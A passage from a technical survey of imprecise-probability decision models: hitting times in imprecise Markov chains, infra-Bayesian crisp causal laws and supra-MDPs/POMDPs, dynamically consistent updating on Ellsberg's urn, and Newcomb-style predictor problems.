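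| Round | Workshop uses | Specialist uses | Chance of repair from workshop | From specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | first | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 2 | first | second | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 3 | second | second | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At first, sending the machine to the specialist looks good for it, so nature prefers the workshop's first extreme point. The second extreme point becomes worse only after the specialist's value has fallen.

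For the lower bound, the starting matrix must already cut off every state that nature can cut off from the target. The upper bound needs a starting matrix that cuts off only the states with no way to the target, and a rule for ties. In the example of staying or moving, moving gives a value of 1/2, and so does staying for one step and then moving. If nature switched to staying, the process would never reach the target and the value would fall to 0. The algorithm therefore keeps its current choice unless another is strictly better.

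The number of rounds is at most the number of extreme points of the whole set of matrices, and Sangalli and colleagues construct a three-state example that reaches this bound. With 50 states and two extreme points for each, the bound would be about 10¹⁵. But in their experiments on random graphs with 10 and 50 states, the average over 1,000 runs never exceeded six rounds, and no run took more than nine. Graphs of intermediate density took the most rounds in some of the tests. Sangalli and colleagues suggest that this is because the effect of a better choice spreads back only one state per round in a sparse graph, while in a complete graph every state is next to the target. They do not prove this, but they give a chain-like example in which the number of rounds grows with the number of states.

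### Finite waiting times and certain arrival

In an ordinary finite Markov chain, the expected time to reach a target is finite if and only if the process is certain to reach it. Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak (2026), in *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, ask whether this equivalence still holds when the transition probabilities are set-valued.

The upper expected hitting time is finite exactly when the lower probability of ever arriving is 1. In that case the process is certain to arrive under every matrix, so the expected time is finite under each. Krak and colleagues had proved that some matrix attains the upper expected time, so it is finite too. For the machine in the workshop, the lower probability of repair is only 0.50, so the upper expected time until repair is infinite.

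Swapping "lower" and "upper" breaks the equivalence. Suppose that nature can choose any whole number n from 2 upwards, and that at each step the process then reaches the target with probability 1/n, falls into a trap with probability 1/n², and otherwise stays where it is. Nature can also make the process stay where it is with certainty. Under the choice of n, the process reaches the target with probability n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows, so the upper hitting probability is 1. But the expected time is infinite under every matrix, because each one leaves either a positive chance of the trap or no chance of the target. The credal set has infinitely many extreme points, and no member attains the upper hitting probability. If every credal set has finitely many extreme points, the algorithm for upper hitting probabilities stops at a matrix that attains the upper bound, so an upper hitting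 probability of 1 does guarantee a finite lower expected time.

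## 2020 to 2025: infra-Bayesian hypotheses as decision processes with set-valued transitions

In a robust decision process, the planner knows the transition sets in advance. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) set out in online posts from 2020, instead considers a learner that does not know which process it faces and may have no hypothesis that is exactly true.

### Why not average over the set?

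On the AXRP podcast, Filan (2021) asked Kosoy why a learner should keep a credal set when a Bayesian can put a prior over its members and do well on any of them. Kosoy replied that such a prior averages out to a single distribution, which gives definite predictions about every part of the world. The learner has to compute those predictions, so it is in effect certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute.

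A Bayesian who holds the hypothesis that every other bit of a sequence is 0 must also have a rule that gives each of the remaining, open bits a probability. For any such rule, there is a sequence that fits the hypothesis and whose open bits are 1 exactly when the rule gives 1 a probability below 1/2. On that sequence, a learner follows the rule and bets one unit at even odds on the likelier value of each bit. Over the first 1,000 bits, it wins 500 units on the constrained bits and loses up to 500 on the open ones. A learner who keeps the credal set doesn't bet on the open bits and ends with 500.

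A Bayesian who treats the open bits as fair coin tosses sees no gain in betting at even odds and also keeps the 500. But if someone offers slightly better odds on 1, this Bayesian bets on 1 every time, even though the open bits may all be 0.

### From environments to a crisp causal law

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis has to cover a learner who acts, so its credal sets must depend on what the learner does. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Brittany Gelb's introductory series, builds the simplest kind, the crisp causal law, in four steps:

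1. Take a set E of environments. Each environment μ gives the next observation o a probability μ(o | h, a) after any history h and action a.
2. Take a policy π, which names one action after each history.
3. Combine the policy with each environment. A history whose actions agree with π has a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its observations, and every other history has probability 0. Write μ^π for this distribution.
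4. Form the closed convex hull of these distributions, which is a credal set over whole histories.

The law is the map from policies to credal sets, and the maximin rule picks a policy from it:

$$\Lambda_E(\pi)=\overline{\mathrm{conv}}\{\mu^{\pi}:\mu\in E\},\qquad \max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\Lambda_E(\pi)}E_P[R].$$

In the room with two buttons, one button always pays 1 and the other never pays, so the set E has two environments, one for each button that might pay. With three presses and no discounting, a policy that presses left and then stays with the button that pays earns 3 if left pays and 2 if right pays. Its credal set contains the mixtures of two histories, each certain in one environment, and its lower expectation is 2. Alternating between the buttons guarantees only 1, and always pressing left guarantees 0.

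Taking the convex hull does not lower the guarantee here because it mixes whole histories. Mixing the transition probabilities instead would lower it, as in Grand-Clément's version of the room.

The policies are deterministic because the theory treats any random device as part of the environment. A planner who tosses a fair coin for the first press expects 2.5 from either room. In an infra-Bayesian model, the coin's result is an observation, and the learner may rely on the coin being fair only if it is fair in every environment in E. The model can therefore allow for a coin that is biased or that somebody else can read.

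Different sets of environments can generate the same law. Suppose the learner presses either the left or the right button once, and E contains one environment that always pays and one that never does. Adding a third that pays only for the left button does not change the law. The third environment behaves like the first if the learner presses left and like the second if the learner presses right, so every policy keeps the same credal set. The theory therefore takes the law as the hypothesis, not the set that generates it.

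A learner usually has several laws and, as Kosoy told Filan, a prior over them. It takes the worst case within each law and uses the prior to average across laws. Suppose that the two-button law has probability 0.95, and that a law under which every policy may earn nothing has probability 0.05. Staying with the rewarded button is then worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, and alternating is worth 0.95. The second law adds zero to the value of every policy, so it does not affect the choice. An infra-Bayesian learner therefore need not guard against disasters that it cannot prevent.

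### The supra-MDP beside White and Eldeib's process

A law assigns a credal set over infinite histories to every policy, and listing these sets is impossible. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* (Gelb, 2025) describes a compact way to specify some laws. A crisp supra-MDP has states, a starting state, actions, a loss for each state and action, a discount factor, and a map T that gives a credal set over next states for each state and action. Gelb notes that it differs from an ordinary decision process only in T.

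In *Efficient Solutions to Factored MDPs with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, Delgado, Sanner and colleagues (2009) define the older model the same way, as an ordinary MDP with the transition distribution replaced by a set of distributions. They credit the name "MDP with imprecise transition probabilities" to White and Eldeib. The table compares the two definitions.

| | White and Eldeib's process | Gelb's supra-MDP |
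|---|---|---|
| States and actions | Finitely many | Any sets, but finite for the main results |
| Starting state | None specified | One, known to the planner |
| Transitions | Distributions that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities | Any credal set |
| Payoff | A reward for each state and action | A loss between 0 and 1 for each state and action |
| Future payoffs | Discount factor γ | Discount factor γ |
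| Nature | May choose afresh for each state, action and time | May also respond to the whole history |
| Objective | Highest worst-case total reward | Lowest worst-case total loss |

Subtracting each loss from 1 turns it into a reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. The prefix "supra" refers to the largest expected loss, as "infra" refers to the smallest expected reward. Gelb calls a supra-MDP polytopic if each credal set has finitely many extreme points. With finitely many states and actions, a polytopic supra-MDP is White and Eldeib's process with a starting state.

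The supra-MDP allows more general credal sets, which may have curved boundaries, as Iyengar's relative-entropy sets also may. Gelb also mentions a variant in which T gives credal sets over pairs of next state and loss. Nature can then link the two, for instance by making a high loss likely only when the next state is good.

Her method of approximating a large process by a small supra-MDP merges states as Dean, Givan and Leach do, except that the merged state keeps the mixtures of its members' distributions instead of intervals. In the earlier example of two merged states, this gives expected values from 4.4 to 5.8, compared with 4.0 to 6.2 with intervals.

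### Tigers two years ahead

Gelb's example, adapted from a study by Chadès and colleagues, concerns a population of Sumatran tigers. Each year a conservation group either manages the population with patrols against poachers or spends the money elsewhere. With management, the tigers die out within the year with probability 0.06. Without it, poaching is high and the probability of extinction depends on how well the subpopulations connect. The group estimates it at 0.2 for 25% connectivity and 0.08 for 50%. Nobody can measure connectivity directly, and it changes with conditions such as the supply of prey, so the group uses the whole range from 0.08 to 0.2.

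Suppose that a year with living tigers is worth 10, that management costs 1, that extinct tigers are worth 0, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Backward recursion starts from the last year:

- **One year left.** Managing earns 9 and doing nothing earns 10, so the group does nothing. Living tigers are worth 10.
- **Two years left.** Managing earns 9 now and 0.9 × 0.94 × 10 = 8.46 later, a total of 17.46. If the group does nothing, nature chooses the extinction risk of 0.2, because living tigers are worth more than extinct ones. The total is 10 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 17.20. The group manages, and living tigers are worth 17.46.
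- **Three years left.** Managing is worth 23.77 and doing nothing 22.57, so the group manages again.

With two years left, the decision depends on whether the group considers the whole credal set. A group that used only the midpoint of the range, 0.14, would expect 17.74 from doing nothing and would choose not to manage. Over an unlimited future, managing every year is worth 58.4, while doing nothing every year is worth between 35.7 and 58.1. Managing is better even at the lowest risk, so learning more about connectivity would not change the group's decision.

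Gelb's printed recursion for finite horizons carries back only the last year's loss. The calculation above also counts each earlier year's reward, as a discounted total requires, so it is the max-min Bellman equation.

### Copolicies and the third reading

A supra-MDP becomes a crisp causal law through copolicies. A copolicy σ is a rule for nature. After each history h and action a, it picks a distribution over next states from the credal set for the current state:

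$$\sigma(h,a)\in T(s_h,a),\qquad s_h=\text{the last state in }h.$$

If the learner observes the state, a copolicy is an environment, because both map a history and an action to a distribution over what comes next. The set of all copolicies generates the law. An ordinary decision process has only one copolicy, because each of its transition sets has only one member.

The credal set depends only on the current state and action, but nature's choice within it may depend on everything that has happened. Suppose the tigers' risk of dying out in a year without management is 0.08 if the group managed the year before, because the poachers have left, and 0.2 otherwise. The tigers survive two years with probability 0.94 × 0.92 = 0.86 if the group manages and then stops, and with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if it never manages. The current state, "alive", doesn't determine the risk in a year without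 management, so this environment is not Markovian in the state, but the supra-MDP still allows it.

A copolicy can choose transition probabilities based on the history, as de Cooman and colleagues allow in imprecise Markov chains. A supra-MDP with only one action is an imprecise Markov chain. Its copolicies are the compatible probability trees, and its law is a single credal set over paths.

### One policy for every year, and a game

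Appel and Kosoy proved that a supra-MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The proof starts from any optimal policy and replaces everything after step n with the policy that is optimal from the state reached at that step. This cannot lower the worst-case total, because nature's earlier choices do not restrict its later ones. Repeating this for n = 0, 1, 2, … gives a policy that depends only on the state in the limit. In the tiger example, that policy is to manage whenever there are tigers left.

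The result itself is old. Delgado and colleagues credited it to Satia and Lave in 2009, and Iyengar had proved it for rectangular sets.

The proof splits the worst case over whole histories into a worst case over the first n steps and a worst case over what follows. Gelb states this split for all crisp causal laws, but it fails for some. For the coin with a fixed but unknown probability of heads, it would raise the highest probability of exactly one head in two tosses from 1/2 to 3/4, which is the value for a coin whose probability of heads can change with the previous result. The split is valid in a supra-MDP because the sets are rectangular, so the result on stationary policies still holds.

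A supra-MDP is also a game between a planner and nature, whose interests are opposed. In each round, both see the state, the planner chooses an action, nature picks a distribution from the set for that state and action, and the next state is drawn from that distribution. Game theorists call this a single-controller game because the next state depends only on nature's pick, although the planner's action limits what nature can pick. If the sets are polytopic, nature needs only finitely many moves, one for each extreme point. The planner sees the next state but not the distribution it was drawn from.

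Gelb describes nature as picking the distribution that makes the planner's next loss largest. But to minimise the discounted total reward, nature must consider all future rewards, since a state with a good reward next year may lead to bad ones later.

Satia and Lave had already formulated decision processes with set-valued transitions as games in 1973. Gelb puts the game to a new use in learning, obtaining regret bounds for supra-MDPs from algorithms that learn to play against an opponent whose moves they cannot see.

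### States that the learner can work out

The learner often observes something other than the state. Gelb first treats the case where the history of actions and observations determines the state. A function f computes the state from the history, and a copolicy picks from the set for that state.

The hypothesis that every second bit is 0 fits this pattern with three states. In the first, the next bit is unconstrained. In the other two, the next bit must be 0, and they differ in whether the last bit was 0 or 1. The credal set for the first state contains every mixture of the other two, and each of those returns to the first state with certainty. The learner knows the state from the last bit and the number of bits so far. Three states are enough even though the hypothesis covers infinitely many bits and most of its members are uncomputable.

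Gelb calls such models supra-RDPs, after regular decision processes, in which the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state.

### Why supra-MDPs are not enough

No supra-MDP expresses the hypothesis that a coin has a fixed but unknown probability of heads, even if it has a separate state for every history. A supra-MDP that allows heads with probability 1/4 or 3/4 must also allow 1/4 after a head and 3/4 after a tail, since copolicies choose freely after each history. The law for the fixed coin rules this out. The same problem arises in the room with two buttons. A supra-MDP in which either button may give a reward must also allow each button to fail whenever the learner presses it.

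A supra-POMDP avoids this by hiding the state. It has a credal set of distributions over starting states instead of a single starting state, and a function B gives the observation the learner sees in each state. A copolicy picks a starting distribution from that credal set. Then, after each history of states and actions, it picks a distribution over next states from the set for the last state and action. For the coin, the hidden state includes the probability of heads, which nature picks at the start and cannot change. For the buttons, four hidden states are enough to record which button pays and whether the last press paid.

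So a supra-POMDP can express both situations a credal set may describe. Ignorance of something fixed goes into the starting set, and variation from step to step goes into the transition sets. Itoh and Nakamura had already combined set-valued probabilities with hidden states in 2007.

Gelb proves that every crisp causal law comes from some supra-POMDP. The construction is as follows:

1. Let E be the set of all environments compatible with the law, meaning those that produce, with every policy, a distribution in that policy's credal set.
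2. Let the hidden states be pairs (μ, h) of an environment in E and a history.
3. Let the starting credal set contain every distribution over pairs with an empty history.
4. After an action a in state (μ, h), draw an observation o from μ(h, a) and move to the state (μ, hao), in which the history has grown by a and o.
5. Show the learner the last observation.

Nature picks an environment at the start and has no choices after that, because each later transition has a single distribution. The copolicies of this supra-POMDP generate mixtures of the environments in E, and they give the original law.

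The theorem shows how much supra-POMDPs can express, but the construction does not help with planning. Any process becomes Markovian if the state records the entire past, and here the state also records the complete rule that governs the future. The process never returns to a state, so a value computed for one state is of no use in another. Even if E holds only the two environments that generate the button law, the construction needs 170 states for three presses, because each environment has 85 histories of up to three presses (most of them impossible). Four states suffice in a model designed by hand. If E holds all compatible environments, it is convex and usually infinite.

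The construction also represents variation as ignorance about something fixed. In the tiger example, it treats a risk that varies between 0.08 and 0.2 from year to year as a fixed but unknown copolicy, and the two-state model becomes infinite. Converting a law to a supra-POMDP and back returns the same law, but converting a supra-POMDP to its law and back may return a different supra-POMDP, so the compact description can be lost.

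### Credal networks as laws with one action

The strong extension of a credal network is also a crisp causal law for a learner that makes no decisions and observes the network's variables one at a time, parents before children. Choosing one distribution from every credal set gives a Bayesian network, which is an environment that produces each variable from the earlier ones. The strong extension is, by definition, the closed convex hull of the joint distributions of all these networks.

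A supra-MDP for the same intervals gives a different law if its state is the latest variable. In the chain from a fault to an alarm to an operator's report, this supra-MDP lets the operator's reporting probabilities depend on the fault, so its bounds are the wider ones obtained under epistemic irrelevance.

Credal networks use a graph to keep the description short, but none of the topics listed for the five parts of Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is a factored or graphical model. The definition of a supra-MDP does allow one. Suppose the tiger populations in 20 reserves survive independently, each with its own range of extinction risks. The joint process has over a million states, like the workshop with 20 machines, but if nobody manages any reserve, 20 intervals describe its transitions. The credal set for a joint state would be the convex hull of the products of the reserves'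 individual distributions.

Delgado and colleagues had worked out how to plan in such a process by 2009. Each action has a two-layer network whose table entries are unknown, as in their 2011 paper. Backward recursion multiplies the tables by the current value function and sums out the next-state variables one by one. The result for each state and action is a polynomial in the unknown entries, and a numerical solver minimises it to find nature's choice. The solver takes most of the time, so the method stores the polynomials in a decision diagram, a graph that merges states with the same polynomial, and calls the solver once per polynomial. They report that this is up to a hundred times faster than planning state by state. The same method would work for a supra-MDP with this structure, since the Bellman equation is the same.

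### What the authors say they borrowed

Kosoy told Filan in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism is "built upon something called imprecise probability". She had not read much about the field when she had the idea, and had probably heard only its general outline. She said that she and Appel took closed convex sets of distributions from it, and that their main novelty was the connection with reinforcement learning. They also generalised the sets, because plain credal sets have no update rule that keeps the learner's plans consistent.

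She credits the theory of credal sets, but not decision processes that use them. Gelb's post cites work on stochastic games, learning state representations and tigers, but not Satia and Lave, White and Eldeib, Iyengar or Givan. It presents set-valued transitions as the new feature of supra-MDPs, which is true compared with ordinary decision processes.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe robust decision processes as closely related, citing Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, and trace credal sets to Levi and Walley. They present their program as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only problems without states, so it does not plan in a supra-MDP. They see the main difference from robust planning in how the agent represents and updates uncertainty.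 Their agent adds an offset to each probability distribution, a number that records value from outcomes that observation has since ruled out. Gelb's next post, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, likewise replaces the credal sets in supra-POMDPs with more general objects, to model predictors that respond to the learner's policy.

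## 2020 to 2026: updating on observations and environments that depend on the policy

A learner with a single distribution can update on an observation using Bayes's rule, but credal sets have no equally settled rule. The obvious one is to condition every member of the set on the observation. This can violate dynamic consistency, the requirement that a plan judged best beforehand still be judged best after each observation. Infra-Bayesianism therefore extends credal sets, and the same extension lets it describe environments that respond to what the learner would do in situations that never arise.

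### An urn that reverses the plan

The standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the bettor wins 1. Otherwise, the bettor guesses red or black and wins 1 if correct.

If the bettor plans beforehand to name black, any black or yellow ball wins, so the probability of winning is exactly 2/3. If the plan is to name red, any red or yellow ball wins, and the probability of winning is only 1/3 if there are no yellow balls. So the maximin bettor plans to name black.

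The announcement is "not yellow". If b is the probability of black before the announcement, between 0 and 2/3, the conditional probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + b). This is between 1/3 and 1, so the conditional probability of black is between 0 and 2/3. Naming red has a lower expectation of 1/3, and naming black has a lower expectation of 0. The bettor therefore switches to red, although the plan already covered this announcement.

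The switch happens because the worst case for black is now an urn with 60 yellow balls and no black ones. That urn made the announcement unlikely and gave the bettor a 2/3 chance of winning before any choice arose. Conditioning each member of the set separately discards both facts.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, compare two versions of such a bet, one where yellow wins and one where it pays nothing. They show that every update rule they examine from the earlier literature reverses the plan in at least one version. If yellow pays nothing, the best plan is to name red, which has a worst-case chance of winning of 1/3, against 0 for black. Conditioning every member preserves this plan. The maximum likelihood rule keeps only the members that gave the observation its highest probability. The only such member is the urn with no yellow balls, where black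 has probability 2/3 and red 1/3, so this rule reverses the plan if yellow pays nothing, though it preserves the plan if yellow wins.

### Making the set rectangular

One remedy is to change the credal set before anything happens. Suppose a planner has maximin preferences after every history, and these depend only on what can still happen. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, prove that such preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the planner's sets are rectangular and the planner updates them by conditioning each member. They also describe the smallest rectangular set that contains a given set. It allows every combination of the probabilities that the given set allows for each step.

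In the urn, the first step is the announcement, and yellow has a probability between 0 and 2/3. The second step is the colour of a ball that is not yellow, which is red with probability between 1/3 and 1. The rectangular set allows any pair of these probabilities, including no yellow balls together with no black ones.

| Plan | Lower probability of winning, original set | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
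| Name black, yellow wins | 2/3 | 0 |
| Name red, yellow wins | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Name red, yellow pays nothing | 1/3 | 1/9 |

The bettor with the rectangular set plans to name red and does so after the announcement, so the reversal disappears. But this bettor no longer knows that a third of the balls are red, and gives up a known 2/3 chance of winning for a guaranteed chance of at least 1/3. The same kind of loss occurs in Iyengar's urn. Epstein and Schneider say that dynamic consistency may be limiting. Their remedy, the rectangular set, suits a process in which the uncertainty about each step really is independent of the others, as in a supra-MDP. There, conditioning each member of the set separately causes no reversal.

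### Keeping the value of the other branches

The infra-Bayesian remedy leaves the credal set alone and changes the update. Let E be the observed event, f the payoff of a possible continuation, and g the payoff that the plan would have earned outside E. The value of the continuation is

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in M}\Big[\sum_{x\in E}p(x)f(x)+\sum_{x\notin E}p(x)g(x)\Big].$$

For each member p, the learner keeps two things. The first is the part of p inside E, without rescaling it to sum to 1, so that a member that made the observation unlikely has little weight. The second is the offset, the expected payoff from the branches that the observation has ruled out. After "not yellow", with yellow winning 1, the two extreme points become:

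| | Red | Black | Offset | Value of naming red | Value of naming black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The lower values are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, so the plan does not change. With the unscaled probabilities but no offsets, black would have a lower value of 0 and red would still be better.

A second step rescales the values so that a payoff of 0 everywhere in E is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere in E is worth 1:

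$$V'(f)=\frac{V(f)-V(0)}{V(1)-V(0)}.$$

Here V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1, so nothing changes. If yellow pays nothing, both offsets are 0, V(1) is 1/3, and the rescaled values are 1 for red and 0 for black. The 1 means that, in the worst case, naming red is as good as winning with any ball that is not yellow. It does not mean that the ball is certainly red.

With a single distribution, the offset adds the same constant to every continuation, and rescaling removes it, leaving Bayes's rule. In a set of distributions, the offset differs between members, so it affects which member is the worst case.

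Consistency follows almost by definition, since V(f) is the lower expectation of the whole plan, including the branches that did not occur. The learner could reach the same decision by following the original plan without updating. Updating mainly saves memory, because the learner stores one number per member instead of the details of every branch ruled out.

### The price of consistency

A Bayesian can update before knowing the payoffs, but the infra-Bayesian update requires them in advance, along with the learner's policy in the branches not taken, because both determine the offsets. The two versions of the bet had the same credal set and announcement, and only the payoff for yellow determined whether the bettor should name black or red.

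The dependence extends to beliefs about which hypothesis is true. Suppose the bettor gives probability 1/2 to Ellsberg's credal set and 1/2 to an urn known to hold 30 balls of each colour. The infra-Bayesian version of Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its V(1) − V(0), which measures how much is at stake after the observation. For the known urn, this is 2/3 whether yellow wins or pays nothing. For the credal set, it is 1 if yellow wins and 1/3 if yellow pays nothing. After "not yellow" is observed, the credal set's weight rises to 3/5 in the first case and falls to 1/3 in the second. If nothing the learner does after the observation matters under a hypothesis, that hypothesis has a stake of 0 and its weight becomes 0.

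Hanany and Klibanoff show that no cleverer rule would avoid this. Their rules condition only some members of the credal set, and they prove that the choice of members must depend on the decision problem. Their argument adds a third option, and it also works for Ellsberg's urn if that option pays 0.55 for any ball that is not yellow. The option is never the best plan, since it guarantees 0.55 against 2/3 in the first version, where yellow wins, and 0.18 against 1/3 in the second, where yellow pays nothing. For the bettor to keep preferring black in the first version after the announcement, every distribution in the updated set must give black a probability of at least 0.55, and the second version requires the same for red. No distribution gives both colours 0.55, so no single updated set serves both versions.

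The dependence complicates the calculation but need not make it slow. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom describe their algorithms in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (2011) as concise and easy to implement. The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues already uses offsets in problems without states.

In economics, consequentialism is the principle that only outcomes still possible should affect a choice. A consequentialist would object that the ball is not yellow, so what a yellow ball would have paid is irrelevant. Ambiguity-averse people, who like the maximin bettor avoid bets with unknown odds, generally have to give up either this principle or dynamic consistency. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose before and after a signal in a variant of Ellsberg's experiment.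 Most people who were indifferent to ambiguity satisfied both principles, while most who were ambiguity-averse violated at least one. These results describe how people choose and do not settle which principle a learner should keep. Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments state dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better formulation removes the conflict between the two principles.

Kosoy replies to the consequentialist that the same question applies to a Bayesian, whose present beliefs also depend on an earlier self's prior. She defends consistency mainly as a property of learning algorithms. A regret bound measures an algorithm's performance from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to satisfy the bound should keep to that standpoint throughout. She allows exceptions, such as when a learner discovers something by computation and its earlier self would have trusted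 the later reasoning more than its own.

### Whether the update rule was necessary

Kosoy disagrees with accounts that present the update rule as infra-Bayesianism's main contribution on the grounds that the theory of credal sets lacked a good one. She points out that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between actions instead of measures with offsets. This seems to conflict with Hanany and Klibanoff's claim that theirs were the first dynamically consistent rules for such preferences, since they list Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximum likelihood rule among those that are not dynamically consistent. The two claims can both be true if the general form of the 1993 rule leaves open which payoff to assume for the branches ruled out. In the urn example, maximum likelihood amounts to always assuming the best payoff on those branches, which is right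 only if yellow wins. Assuming the payoff that the plan would have earned on them gives the infra-Bayesian update.

She also doubts that the theory needed a good update rule to give guarantees for learners without an exactly true hypothesis. She writes that such a rule is nice to have, but that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice. This fits the supra-MDP, where solving the Bellman equation gives the optimal policy without offsets.

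She was equally undecided about how general hypotheses need to be. Updating usually turns a credal set into a set of measures with offsets, so a theory that requires updating needs this wider class. Her results on learning, however, suggested a class she calls affine, which is even narrower than credal sets. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later extension in which hypotheses describe the world from no particular agent's viewpoint, seemed to work better with a class that credal sets do not cover. She thought a synthesis might be possible but did not have one.

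### Environments that respond to the policy

An environment in a crisp causal law can react to the learner's actions but not to its policy, which includes what the learner would do in situations that never occur. A predictor can react to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the learner may take box B alone or both boxes A and B. Box A holds $1,000, and a perfect predictor has put $1 million in box B if and only if it predicted that the learner would take only box B.

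A crisp causal law with two environments, "B is full" and "B is empty", is the wrong model because it allows nature to fill the box when the agent takes both, which cannot happen in the story. Under this law, taking both boxes earns at least $1,000, while taking B alone may earn nothing, so the maximin agent takes both and gets $1,000.

Infra-Bayesian authors call a map from policies to sets of probability distributions over histories, with or without offsets, a belief function, and distinguish three kinds:

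- **Causal.** Some set of environments generates the belief function. Crisp causal laws are of this kind.
- **Pseudocausal.** There is one fixed set of distributions over whole histories, with the agent's actions included. The policy affects the result only by eliminating histories that contradict it.
- **Acausal.** The set may depend on the policy in any way.

Newcomb's problem is pseudocausal. The fixed set contains all mixtures of two histories, "take B, get $1 million" and "take both, get $1,000". If the agent's policy is to take B, any probability on the second history disappears. This missing probability counts as earning the best possible reward, so nature, which chooses the worst case for the agent, avoids histories that contradict the policy wherever it can. With rewards between 0 and 1, the missing probability is an offset. The updated urn had the same form when yellow won 1, because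 its offset equalled the probability of the ruled-out branch.

### Newcomb's problem as a supra-POMDP

Gelb gives these models a step-by-step form in her post on Newcombian problems. She replaces probability distributions with contributions, which assign nonnegative weights that sum to at most 1. A supracontribution is a closed convex set of contributions that also includes every contribution smaller than one of its members. A fuzzy supra-POMDP is a supra-POMDP whose starting set and transition sets are supracontributions.

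For Newcomb's problem, the hidden state records the policy that the predictor expects:

1. Nature picks any mixture of the two predictions as the starting state.
2. If the agent's action agrees with the prediction, the game moves on with probability 1, and the agent receives $1 million for taking B or $1,000 for taking both.
3. If the action disagrees, the transition set contains only the contribution that gives every state weight 0. All the probability goes missing.

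Gelb scores $1 million as the best outcome, worth 1 as a reward, and $1,000 as the worst, worth 0.

| Agent's policy | Predictor expects B alone | Predictor expects both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | 1 | 1 (contradiction) | 1 |
| Take both | 1 (contradiction) | 0 | 0 |

The maximin agent takes only box B, as does an agent following evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes, so it recommends taking both boxes.

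Another of Gelb's examples, XOR blackmail, reverses the two theories' results. An agent's house has termites with probability 0.01, and termites would cost the agent $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and the agent will not. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because agents who receive the letter and pay have no termites.

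In the supra-POMDP, an agent who pays and is correctly predicted gets the letter with probability 0.99 and expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1 million = $10,990. If nature predicted refusal instead, the agent would lose nothing, because the letter would come only with termites, and the agent would then pay, contradicting the prediction and removing that outcome's probability. An agent who refuses expects to lose $10,000 under either prediction. The maximin agent therefore refuses, as causal decision theory also recommends.

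Including the prediction in the state makes the state space very large, because Gelb's construction has a state for every combination of a policy and a history of observations. With two actions, two observations and ten decisions there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, so the construction shows what the theory can express but is not a practical method of planning.

### Predictions that the agent cannot refute

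The construction fails when both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills B if and only if it expects that the agent would take B alone if it saw B full. The best policy is to take B alone when it is full, which earns $1 million. But nature can predict that an agent with this policy would take both, which leaves B empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction. Its worst case is $1,000, the same as for an agent who would always take both, so the model assigns both policies the same value.

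Pseudocausality is a condition on decision problems that excludes this case. It requires an optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible histories are all consistent with π* is also optimal. In the transparent version, an agent who would take both boxes always finds B empty. Its histories are consistent with an optimal policy that differs only when B is full, yet it earns $1,000 instead of $1 million. Gelb states a theorem for problems that satisfy the condition and that the agent faces repeatedly. Under this theorem, as the discount factor approaches 1, the worst-case value of the supra-POMDP approaches the best value in the original problem, and policies that are optimal for the supra-POMDP in this limit are also optimal for the original problem.

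A small error rate also helps. Suppose the predictor fills B with probability 0.01 even when it expects the agent to take both boxes. An agent who takes B alone when it is full then refutes a wrong prediction 1% of the time. If nature mispredicts this agent in all of 500 rounds, less than 1% of the probability remains, so the misprediction does almost no harm. With enough rounds, taking B alone when it is full is the better policy in the model, worth close to $1 million a round, compared with about $11,000 for taking both boxes.

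The original version of the device, the "Nirvana trick" of Diffractor and Kosoy, sent a mispredicted agent to a state of infinite reward. Any positive chance of refuting a prediction then deters nature from choosing it, even in a single round. The later version, with a finite reward, covers fewer problems but suits learning theory better. Neither version helps against a perfect predictor with transparent boxes, where the chance of refuting the prediction is 0. An acausal belief function can still describe that problem, but a supra-POMDP of Gelb's kind cannot reproduce its solution.

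One reader took the failure as a sign that the theory is about the statistics of an environment and not about how a prediction depends on the agent's reasoning. Kosoy partly agreed, since beliefs have to take a form that the agent can learn. But she disagreed that the theory treats the environment as a black box, saying that the structure of the hypotheses mirrors the structure of the problems.

### Defending the worst case

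In these examples the worst-case rule looks like a convention, since an agent that assumed the best case, with a terrible penalty for contradictions, would also take B alone in Newcomb's problem, as Kosoy has agreed. She uses the worst-case rule because it gives a guarantee that best-case reasoning doesn't. If the learner can learn every hypothesis in its class, and one of them is true of the environment, then with a discount factor near 1 the learner earns at least the reward guaranteed under that hypothesis.

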